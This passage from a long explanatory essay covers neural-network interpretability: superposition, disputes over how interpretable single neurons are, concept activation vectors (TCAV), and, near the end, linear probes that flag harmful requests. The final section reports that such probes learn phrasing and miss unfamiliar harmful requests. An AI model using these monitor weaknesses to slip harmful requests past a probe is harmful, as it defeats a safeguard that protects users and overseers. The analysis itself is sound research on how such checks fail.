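The third kind of evidence is the weights that connect units in neighbouring layers. *Zoom In* describes a car detector that has positive weights from a window detector at the top of its field of view and from a wheel detector at the bottom. These weights show that the unit responds to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues then traced the car detector's connections forward and found that it fed into several units in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing its car signal in dog units.

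Olah and colleagues considered whether unit 4e:55 detected something that cat faces and car fronts have in common. They rejected the idea because the generated images showed eyes and whiskers as well as shiny car bodies. If they were right, neither "cat" nor "car" is an adequate name for the unit. It would also be unclear what the unit could misrepresent, because responding to a car is an error if the unit stands for cats but not if it stands for "cat or car".

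Similar findings in language models led many researchers to switch from studying single neurons to using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features. Anthropic (2023) wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron turns out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

### How three features can share two units

The main explanation for polysemantic units was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a layer with two units has to signal cats, cars and teapots. It can give each a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees from the other two:

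- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- teapot: (−0.5, −0.87)

A photograph of a cat sets the two units to 1 and 0. If a photograph shows several things, each unit's activation is the sum of the activations those things would produce separately. The next layer detects a car by multiplying the first activation by −0.5 and the second by 0.87, then adding the results.

| In the photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Teapot reading |
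|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Teapot | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one of the three features is present, it reads as 1 and the others read as −0.5. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns each −0.5 into 0, so all three readings are correct. When a cat and a car are both present, each reads as only 0.5. When all three features are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0, the same as when none is present.

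Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Let each be present with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two are present with probability 3p²(1 − p), and the squared error is then 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. All three are present with probability p³, with an error of 3. The expected error is therefore

0.5 · 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give the cat and the car a unit each and always read the teapot as 0, which has an expected error of p. If each feature is in half of all photographs, sharing is slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.5. If each is in 1% of them, sharing is about 66 times better, with an error of about 0.00015 against 0.01. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below about 46%. Cat faces and car fronts seem like good candidates for sharing a unit, because each is rare in photographs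 and they appear together even more rarely.

Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training finds such arrangements by itself. Their networks had to squeeze a list of features x into a smaller number of hidden values and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

One experiment used five features and two hidden values, and weighted errors on some features more heavily than errors on others. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature reads as 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A negative constant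 b can cancel this 0.31 before the ReLU, which would otherwise let it through. Networks without the final ReLU never shared directions like this.

In this set-up, rotating all the directions together would work equally well, so features have no reason to line up with individual hidden units. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden units. These units responded to one feature each when features were common, and to several when features were rare. So training can produce polysemantic units by superposition. But Elhage and colleagues chose the features, and the networks only had to copy them, so the experiments don't show that superposition produced the polysemantic units in InceptionV1.

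### A V shape in place of a cat

The 2026 essay interprets unit 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. According to 高 (2026) in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese article on the essay, the unit responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame, the tapering fronts of cars and the V-shaped spray from fireboats. Round faces, balls and wheels reduce its activation. *Zoom In* had ruled out this kind of shared feature.

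Cammarata attributes the mistake to the many photographs of cats and dogs in ImageNet, and to activation maximisation taking shortcuts by adding whiskers and fur. The new method keeps the generated image close to the way activation rises in real photographs. It also looks at what lowers the activation most, since a proposed name should explain both what raises the activation and what lowers it.

The two readings predict different responses to some images:

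| Image | Cat faces and car fronts | V shapes |
|---|---|---|
| A cat with a round, flat face | active | inactive |
| A van with a flat, upright front | active | inactive |
| A slice of pizza, point down | inactive | active |
| The spray from a fireboat | inactive | active |

The fireboats and round faces support the idea that the unit responds to a V shape. But activation maximisation only adds details that raise the activation, so if it draws whiskers, whiskers must have some effect on the unit. The important comparison is between the size of this effect and that of a bare V. It would help to know how strongly the unit responds to a V that is not part of an animal or a car, and to a cat whose face is not V-shaped.

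The car signal among the dog units also has a new explanation. According to 高, Cammarata's team traced and cut the connections and concluded that these units detect whether something is symmetrical and facing the camera, as both the front of a car and a dog looking at the photographer are. Cammarata adds that no later unit uses the combination of dog units to recover the car signal, as one would have to if the network were storing the signal there. *Zoom In* showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata never saw another.

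Even if both examples were mistakes, InceptionV1's last layer still had many units that nobody could interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. This is good evidence that a network of this size doesn't need many uninterpretable units to classify images. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader units rather than units that combined unrelated things. For example, one car unit covered many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate units for each kind.

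In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut a layer from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Signals can't bypass this layer, so superposition would seem most likely here. All ten units were interpretable, and one of them combined ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. However, the layer mainly handles curves and similar shapes, which appear in almost every photograph. Elhage and colleagues found that sharing units is more useful when features are rare, so their theory also predicts less sharing for curves than for fireboats. The experiments on whole networks are more relevant to that prediction because they include the late layers, where rare objects matter.

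### Poles and offshoots

Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a unit's activation. A unit with a ReLU can't output negative numbers, but many current language models use a different design. Each unit computes two weighted sums, called the gate and the up value, and outputs

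a = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z for large positive numbers and close to 0 for large negative ones. With a gate of 3, the activation is about 5.7 if the up value is 2 and about −5.7 if it is −2. With a gate of −3, the activation is close to 0 for either up value. A unit can therefore have a large positive or a large negative activation, and Cammarata counts the two separately.

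This way of counting makes units look cleaner than the older standard did. A unit that responds to cats at one pole and teapots at the other has two clean poles, but the unit as a whole is polysemantic. In the example with three features, unit 2 is positive only for cars and negative only for teapots, so each pole responds to one feature even though the layer is in superposition. The opposite pairs that Elhage and colleagues found would score perfectly. The 90% figure alone therefore can't rule out superposition. A more informative figure would be how often the two poles of a unit are related, as V shapes and round shapes are.

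The estimate is still far from earlier ones. In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median unit of a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of units interpretable by its least strict measure. The models, the tools and the definition of success have changed since, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the networks.

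Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to recursive generalization, in which a unit extends during training to things related to its original trigger, then to things related to those. One unit detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit would find two seemingly unrelated triggers. In an image example from 高, a unit for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

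Under superposition, a network combines features only because they seldom interfere, so many combinations are almost equally good, and a network trained from other random weights might pair cats with teapots. If units instead grow by generalising, the partners should be related every time. One could test this by training many copies of a network and comparing the combinations. Watching a single unit grow can also show whether the intermediate steps really occurred or someone made them up afterwards.

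### What single units do in language models

Three studies from 2026 test units in language models more systematically. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, and Cammarata is a co-author. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of units called experts. For every token, they switched off the 92.2% of expert units with the weakest activations. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so most of the expert units' contribution comes from their strongest activations.

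They then asked what each unit does when strongly active. For many activations of the same unit, they traced which earlier units drove it and which later units used its output, then grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most units had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the unit's effect. Tigges and colleagues also say that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

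Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each unit, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the unit would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers replaced the unit's strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage from switching the unit off, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
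- Agents wrote texts from the description that activated the units more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is limited evidence that the descriptions are precise. A random passage seldom has anything to do with the unit, so a description can be much too broad and still pass. If a unit responds only to Denver, the description "Colorado" will separate its passages from random ones almost perfectly. The 73% is better evidence, because the predictions have to be right for each token and the rest of the model has to be able to use them.

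Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many units a model needs for one specific ability. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which has to continue with "have" instead of "has". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activation. If m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb form,

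faithfulness = (m with only the kept units − m with every unit averaged) / (m of the full model − m with every unit averaged)

Suppose the full model prefers "have" by 8 points, the model with every unit averaged has no preference, and the kept units alone give 7.6. Their faithfulness is 7.6/8 = 0.95. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, averaging only the units they had kept before and checking that the preference disappeared. About 200 units were enough for almost perfect results on both tests, counting a unit separately at each position in the sentence. Sparse autoencoders needed about the same number of features.

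Earlier comparisons made units look much worse, partly because researchers measured a layer's output after it had mixed its units together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. This fits the rotation test on AlexNet, where mixing the units also destroyed something useful.

A small circuit doesn't show that its units are monosemantic. In the example with cats, cars and teapots, unit 1 alone is enough to recognise a cat when each photograph contains only one thing, even though it also responds to cars and teapots. Similarly, some of the 200 units may do something unrelated to grammar in other texts. Arora and colleagues have better evidence for a question that requires going from a city to its state and then to that state's capital. They found small sets of units for steps such as city to state, and changing these units changed the model's answer.

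Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a unit adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In a transformer, each unit adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into the words they promote and checked their interpretations by switching units off or moving their output to other layers. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those units stood for concepts related to the fact.

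One example is a unit in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem as unrelated as cats and cars, but the unit has the same simple effect in both cases. An automatic description of the unit's inputs didn't mention "John".

But the 1% applies to single occasions, and a unit could contribute one concept on one occasion and an unrelated one on another. For example, its positive and negative activations could contribute unrelated concepts, since reversing the sign of the activation reverses the vector. The result is therefore compatible with some units being polysemantic. It does suggest that the other units and the context usually determine which concept a unit contributes, which may be enough for the later layers. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,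 Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), also uses single units to detect harmful text, usually with less success than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Both sides could be right about different parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the units that write to it. All the layers share the residual stream, so compression is much more necessary there, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, researchers may be able to interpret the units one by one but still need directions to interpret the vectors that pass between layers.

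### Too many units, and the wrong texts

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, the study measured how many units it has to keep per token if the prediction error may rise by at most 2.9%, the increase in Tigges and colleagues' experiment. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of units grew 36-fold. The table covers the four families without experts.

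| Family | Parameters | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

This doesn't contradict the 200-unit result for grammar, because that circuit only chooses between two forms of a verb, while these units support every prediction the model makes. It also doesn't show that any of the units is polysemantic. But nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand how a model chose one word, even if all of them are correct.

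The study also casts doubt on the 92.2%, because Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active units under the same rule, not 7.8%. With all units ranked together, it needed 12%. Units in experts may also look selective because of the router. If an expert receives only tokens about cooking, its units cannot respond to anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens by similarity without the router made the units look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

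The choice of texts can have a similar effect. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a description of what a unit does should be judged by its predictions in new situations, since one reason to look inside models is to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet. The essay proposes testing descriptions on random words, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A description should also reveal more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

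This objection seems strong to me, because the choice of dataset has led to mistakes before. Cammarata blames the original mistake about unit 4e:55 on the abundance of cats and dogs in ImageNet, and Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of units changed with the dataset. Tigges and colleagues discuss a unit that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The tornado response would have been easy to miss in a narrower collection of texts.

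Other researchers object to the conclusions people have drawn. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an article in MIT Technology Review in which Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of units matter is still an open question.

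Potts made this criticism before the technical companion appeared in November. The companion answers part of it with measurements, but these come from a different model from the one behind the 90% estimate, and inneratom-ai is still preparing a test of that estimate. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% also measure different things. A researcher can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still have little idea why the network made a particular decision.

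### What counts as one job

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on whether weak activations count. A unit for Donald Trump also activates, more weakly, on MAGA hats and people around Trump, and a unit for the Titanic does so on other voyages and steam engines. If these count, each unit responds to several related things rather than one. Related activations can also be mistaken for unrelated ones. Some of the Titanic unit's came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it examined only the preceding text.

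Cammarata thinks the exact count matters little compared with why things share a unit. That is reasonable, but it is easy to find a reason after the fact. Colorado and tornadoes could belong together because Colorado has tornadoes, or because "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same three letters. A chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, as the one from rapeseed to broccoli shows. Testing a description on new inputs helps, but "cat faces or car fronts" is also short and might predict a unit's activations very well. The modes in Tigges and colleagues' study offer a better test, because two triggers count as one job only if the network handles them similarly.

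People may be able to describe what a unit responds to without having a concept that matches it. "Faces the camera and is symmetrical" is easy to understand, but people have no word for it and seldom sort things that way. One word describes what the "John" unit responds to, but the apostle and the password cracker have only their name in common.

Even if every unit in a network had a single function, there might be no unit for the property the network is supposed to detect. In Network B, the spam filter with a hidden unit for each pair of cues, every hidden unit has a clear function, such as responding to messages that contain both "free" and a link, but none responds to all spam. Similarly, the new reading of unit 4e:55 makes it easier to understand, as a unit for a shape that cats and cars often have rather than for cats and cars themselves, but that shape is only a cue.

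## Stripes and zebras: testing a direction instead of a unit

Network Dissection labels single units with concepts from a fixed list. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which has neither restriction. A researcher chooses any concept, such as being striped, and defines it with example photographs. The method then looks for a direction in one layer's activations that corresponds to the concept and tests whether moving along it changes the classifier's score for a class such as zebra. A dedicated stripe unit would be the special case in which the direction gives weight to only one unit.

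### From photographs to a score

To find out whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher would:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to this classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, v.
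5. For each photograph of a zebra, compute how the zebra score would change if the layer's activations moved very slightly along v.

The last step uses the gradient of the zebra score, a list of how fast the score rises as each activation increases. If a is the layer's activations on a photograph and h(a) is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them, the sensitivity to stripes is

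S = ∇h(a) · v

Suppose the layer has two units and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. If the gradient for another is (1, −1), then S = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the same step would lower the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive, which is 0.5 for these two.

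The gradient can differ between photographs because many units are active on some and inactive on others. In the last hidden layer, however, the zebra score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient is the same for every photograph and a single concept vector can only get a TCAV score of 0 or 1.

The TCAV score also does not depend on the size of S. A concept that raises the zebra score by a tiny amount on every photograph gets a perfect 1, while one that raises it a lot on 60% of them gets 0.6. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for size.

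Step 3 produces a vector even if the "concept" photographs are random, so Kim and colleagues trained each concept vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random photographs. They kept a concept only if its average score differed significantly from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

This control catches meaningless vectors, but it is easy to pass. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 passes because it is more than three standard errors from 0.5. The control also can't catch a vector that reliably represents the wrong thing, because its scores would be consistent too.

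### Zebras, fire engines and eyes

Kim and colleagues tested two image classifiers, GoogLeNet (the network with the cat-and-car unit) and its successor Inception V3. In many tests, they trained the vector to distinguish a concept from related ones, such as stripes from other textures, instead of from random photographs. "Striped" was consistently the most important texture for zebras. "Red" was important for fire engines, and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Some results were less welcome, with a vector for "female" highly relevant to aprons and one for a particular race relevant to ping-pong balls. Of all these concepts, only "Siberian husky" was a category the networks had learned to name.

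These results are plausible but could still be wrong. The best evidence in the paper is an experiment in which Kim and colleagues could check TCAV scores independently. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions. A network could learn to recognise a cab from the picture, from the word "cab", or from both. To find out which, they tested the networks on photographs without captions. All four still recognised cabs well, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable captions did better on this test, and their TCAV scores for the picture were also higher.

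In this experiment, the scores agreed with what happened when the researchers removed a cue. But a picture and a printed word are very different, and stripes are probably harder to separate from a zebra's other distinguishing features.

Kim and colleagues also studied a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, the signs that doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For level 1, a kind of aneurysm that usually indicates a higher level also had a high score. They connect this to the network's common error of grading level 1 eyes as level 2. A doctor they consulted wanted to make the network rely less on aneurysms for level 1.

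The connection is weaker than it looks. If aneurysms raise the score for level 1, that alone should make the network more likely to choose level 1, not level 2. Explaining the error requires knowing whether aneurysms raise the score for level 2 even more.

### Which concept do the photographs define?

The researcher calls the vector "striped", but the network receives only the photographs. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that a set of examples never fully determines what a concept means. Freiesleben illustrates this with photographs of basketballs. If the basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the vector may stand for "orange" rather than "basketball". Similarly, if the photographs of striped fabric all have strong contrasts, or all show a flat surface that fills the picture, the vector may stand for one of those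 features.

Kim and colleagues made a vector from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The pictures closest to the vector showed pinstripes, presumably because many of the executives wore suits. Sorting pictures this way is useful for checking what a vector has picked up, although someone still has to notice the pattern.

Better-chosen photographs can rule out particular alternatives to stripes. If the comparison set contains checkerboards and spotted fabric, neither contrast nor flatness will separate it from the striped set. Räz suggests combining several methods with different weaknesses and testing them on artificial images in which the intermediate concepts are also labelled.

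Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining Explainability* how much the comparison set can matter. They trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and made vectors for signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular blood vessels. With random images for comparison, the linear classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the vectors for opposite signs were then often more similar to each other than to those for any other sign. "Regular blood vessels" had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with "irregular blood vessels" and zero or less with every other sign. Both vectors may have partly represented visible blood vessels of any kind, since both had been trained against images without any.

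The TCAV scores nevertheless looked reasonable. They were similar for both comparison sets, and the irregular signs had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores for these signs. This also weakens the evidence from the retinopathy network, because scores can agree with medical knowledge even when the vectors don't represent the concepts they are named after.

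### Overlapping concepts

Even well-chosen photographs can give a vector that overlaps with another concept, because the network may have learned to associate the two. Nicolson and colleagues tested this with artificial pictures of coloured, patterned shapes. They trained two networks to recognise striped triangles of any colour, one on pictures in which colour and shape were unrelated, and the other on pictures in which only triangles could be red. In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers, but in the second, "red" did too.

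Nicolson and colleagues call the score for "red" misleading. The network found all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. But perfect accuracy shows only that it didn't need red. Anything red in these pictures was a triangle, so the network could have used red as evidence in addition to shape. Testing it on red striped squares would help to decide whether it did. If it mistook them for striped triangles more often than it mistook blue striped squares, the score for "red" would be correct.

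For zebras, "striped" may overlap with "grassland" or "four-legged" in the same way, since many of the stripes in a network's training photographs are on four-legged animals in grass. A high score for stripes could then be partly due to the grass.

### Different layers and different runs

TCAV tests one layer at a time, and the results can differ between layers. In a network called ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues found that "striped" raised the scores for tigers and leopards in one late layer, while tests on earlier layers suggested that it made no difference. Yet a linear classifier could recognise stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer they tested.

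To measure how common this is, they counted in how many layers a concept's score fell on the same side of the average for random vectors. In ResNet-50, at least a quarter of the layers differed from the rest for 14% of the concept-category pairs they tested. In the networks for artificial pictures, the figure was 23%. An even split between layers was rare (2.1% and 5.5%).

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the vectors in different layers represent different parts of a concept. An early layer might respond to parallel lines and a later one to an animal's striped coat. If so, the scores for both layers could be right, but neither would show whether the network as a whole uses stripes. They recommend testing several layers.

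Scores also vary with the choice of random photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that a researcher may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters. Using ten times as many random photographs reduces the vector's variance to about a tenth, but in most of their experiments the variance of the TCAV score hardly changed. They attribute this largely to borderline images, for which S is close to zero. A tiny change in the vector can turn S from 0.001 to −0.001, and the image then counts as 0 instead of 1.

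They recommend dividing the random photographs among many runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree. They would use all the photographs for one vector and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

contribution of an image = Φ(S / τ)

Here τ is the standard deviation of S due to the choice of photographs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If τ is 0.4, the two zebras from the first example contribute Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(−0.5) = 0.31 instead of 1 and 0. Under the paper's assumptions, each Φ value is the probability that the concept's true effect on that image is positive.

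This seems better than averaging many runs, because vectors trained on fewer photographs are noisier and pull the average towards 0.5. But it accounts only for uncertainty about the sign of S. With enough photographs, τ becomes very small, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image will again score close to 1.

### A small step is not an intervention

TCAV computes the effect of an extremely small change to the network's activations, without making the change. That effect can differ greatly from the effect of removing the concept.

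Suppose a network has an internal stripe signal s, and its zebra score is 5s until s reaches 3, after which it stays at 15. On a clear photograph of a zebra, s might be 4. Strengthening the signal slightly would not change the score, so S is 0 and the photograph lowers the TCAV score for stripes. But removing the signal would reduce the zebra score from 15 to 0. Suppose a second network recognises zebras almost entirely by their shape and adds only 0.01s for stripes. Its TCAV score for stripes is 1, although removing the signal would lower the zebra score for the same photograph by only 0.04. TCAV therefore gives stripes a higher score in the network that hardly uses them than in the one that depends on them completely.

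A stronger test would remove the part of the network's activations for each zebra image that lies along the stripe vector, then count how many zebras the network still recognises. Tigges and colleagues did something similar with sentiment, and found that the direction from an ordinary linear probe reversed far fewer judgements than the best direction they found. Removing the part along the stripe vector might therefore have little effect even if the network uses stripes, because the network may represent them along a somewhat different direction.

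The network also might not represent the concept along a direction. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) warns that TCAV can underestimate what a network has learned when no flat boundary separates the examples of a concept from other inputs.

### Features that nobody thought to test

Even a perfect version of TCAV could only test concepts for which someone has supplied examples. A high score for stripes doesn't show that stripes are the main concept the network uses, since an untested one could matter more. Freiesleben points out that the method can't discover concepts that people don't have, because nobody could collect examples of them.

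In a related case, Kim and colleagues made a picture that looked like random noise but that the network classified as a zebra with 100% confidence. The TCAV scores for such pictures were distributed differently from those for real zebras, which suggests that the network classified these pictures in some other way, though the scores don't show how.

Work by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), which Freiesleben discusses, suggests that such pictures do more than exploit meaningless flaws in a network. They changed photographs so slightly that people could not see the difference, but a trained network put them in another category. They then labelled each photograph with that category, so a dog that the network now took for a cat was labelled "cat", and trained a new network only on these photographs. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network was much better than chance at classifying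 ordinary photographs with correct labels. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that really do go with cats.

Freiesleben gives the example of a fine texture typical of sweaters. It could be a reliable sign of a sweater, but people don't need it because they can see the sleeves from a distance. Freiesleben and König add that people share concepts partly because they have to talk to one another, while training does not require an image classifier to do this. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* notes that probes can also find important directions without labelled examples, but people may not be able to interpret those directions.

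TCAV can also mislead when people have a word for what the network uses. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly answered "cat", but standard networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "elephant". According to Freiesleben, when networks use shape, they are more likely to use the shape of small parts than that of the whole object.

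Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network recognises zebras by their overall shape, and makes a vector for "horse-shaped" from photographs of horses. Horses and zebras also both have short fur, manes and hooves. If the network uses only those features, the vector could still get a high TCAV score, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses overall shape. Silhouettes of horses filled with other textures would be better examples, but only someone who already suspected the problem would think of using them.

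## Harmful requests: what a trained probe detects

One way for companies that run language models to detect harmful requests is to train a probe on the model's activations. Harmfulness is as abstract as spamminess, because it depends on what someone could do with the answer. It also has telltale words, but these can appear in harmless requests too. For example, "How to kill a Python process" is about stopping a running computer program.

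### Training a probe on requests

To train such a probe, a researcher runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the language model and records the activations of one layer, usually at the last token. The model processes text from left to right, so the activations at the last token can contain information about the whole request. A common linear probe is logistic regression, which some spam filters also use, but the probe's inputs are activations instead of the words of a message.

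A probe can be right about 99% of new requests even if the model does not represent harm. The model's weights never changed and the probe can only add up activations, so the information it uses must already be in the activations. But that information may not be about harm, because the probe learns to use anything that separates the two sets of requests, and sets from different sources differ in many other ways. Inferring from the probe's accuracy that the model represents harm relies on an assumption. Davies and Khakzar describe a strong form of it, in which a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it.

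### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmful requests came from public collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from collections of ordinary instructions for language models, such as Alpaca and Dolly. The probes were support vector machines, which are trained to separate the two sets with the widest possible gap.

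When the training and test requests came from the same collections, accuracy was consistently above 98%. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on collections not used in training. For the largest model in each family, the table shows the share of requests that the probes flagged as harmful. A good probe would flag almost nothing in Dolly and almost everything in the other two.

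| Model | Harmful requests in training | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
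| Qwen2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

The best probe on any of the seven models flagged 43.4% of AdvBench. In nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless requests in Dolly than of the harmful ones in HarmBench. Too high a threshold for flagging can't fully explain this, because the probes would still have flagged harmful requests more often than harmless ones.

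One possible reason is grammatical form. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca contains instructions. A probe that had learned to flag questions would do very well on these two collections and then miss harmful instructions. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their other experiments show that phrasing matters a great deal.

### Harmless requests with harmful phrasing

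Wang and colleagues first checked how well the familiar collections can be told apart without a language model. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, relatives of Graham's spam filter, on counts of single words and short sequences of words. The classifiers were right 84–100% of the time, and more than 95% for most pairs of collections. Counting words is therefore enough to pass the usual test, although this doesn't show that the probes passed it that way.

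The next experiment is stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, another language model, replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then gave the altered requests to probes trained on the originals. In a further step, GPT-4o reworded the altered requests without changing what they asked for. These are the results for probes that had Alpaca as their harmless training set:

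| Model | Collection | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Accuracy, altered and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
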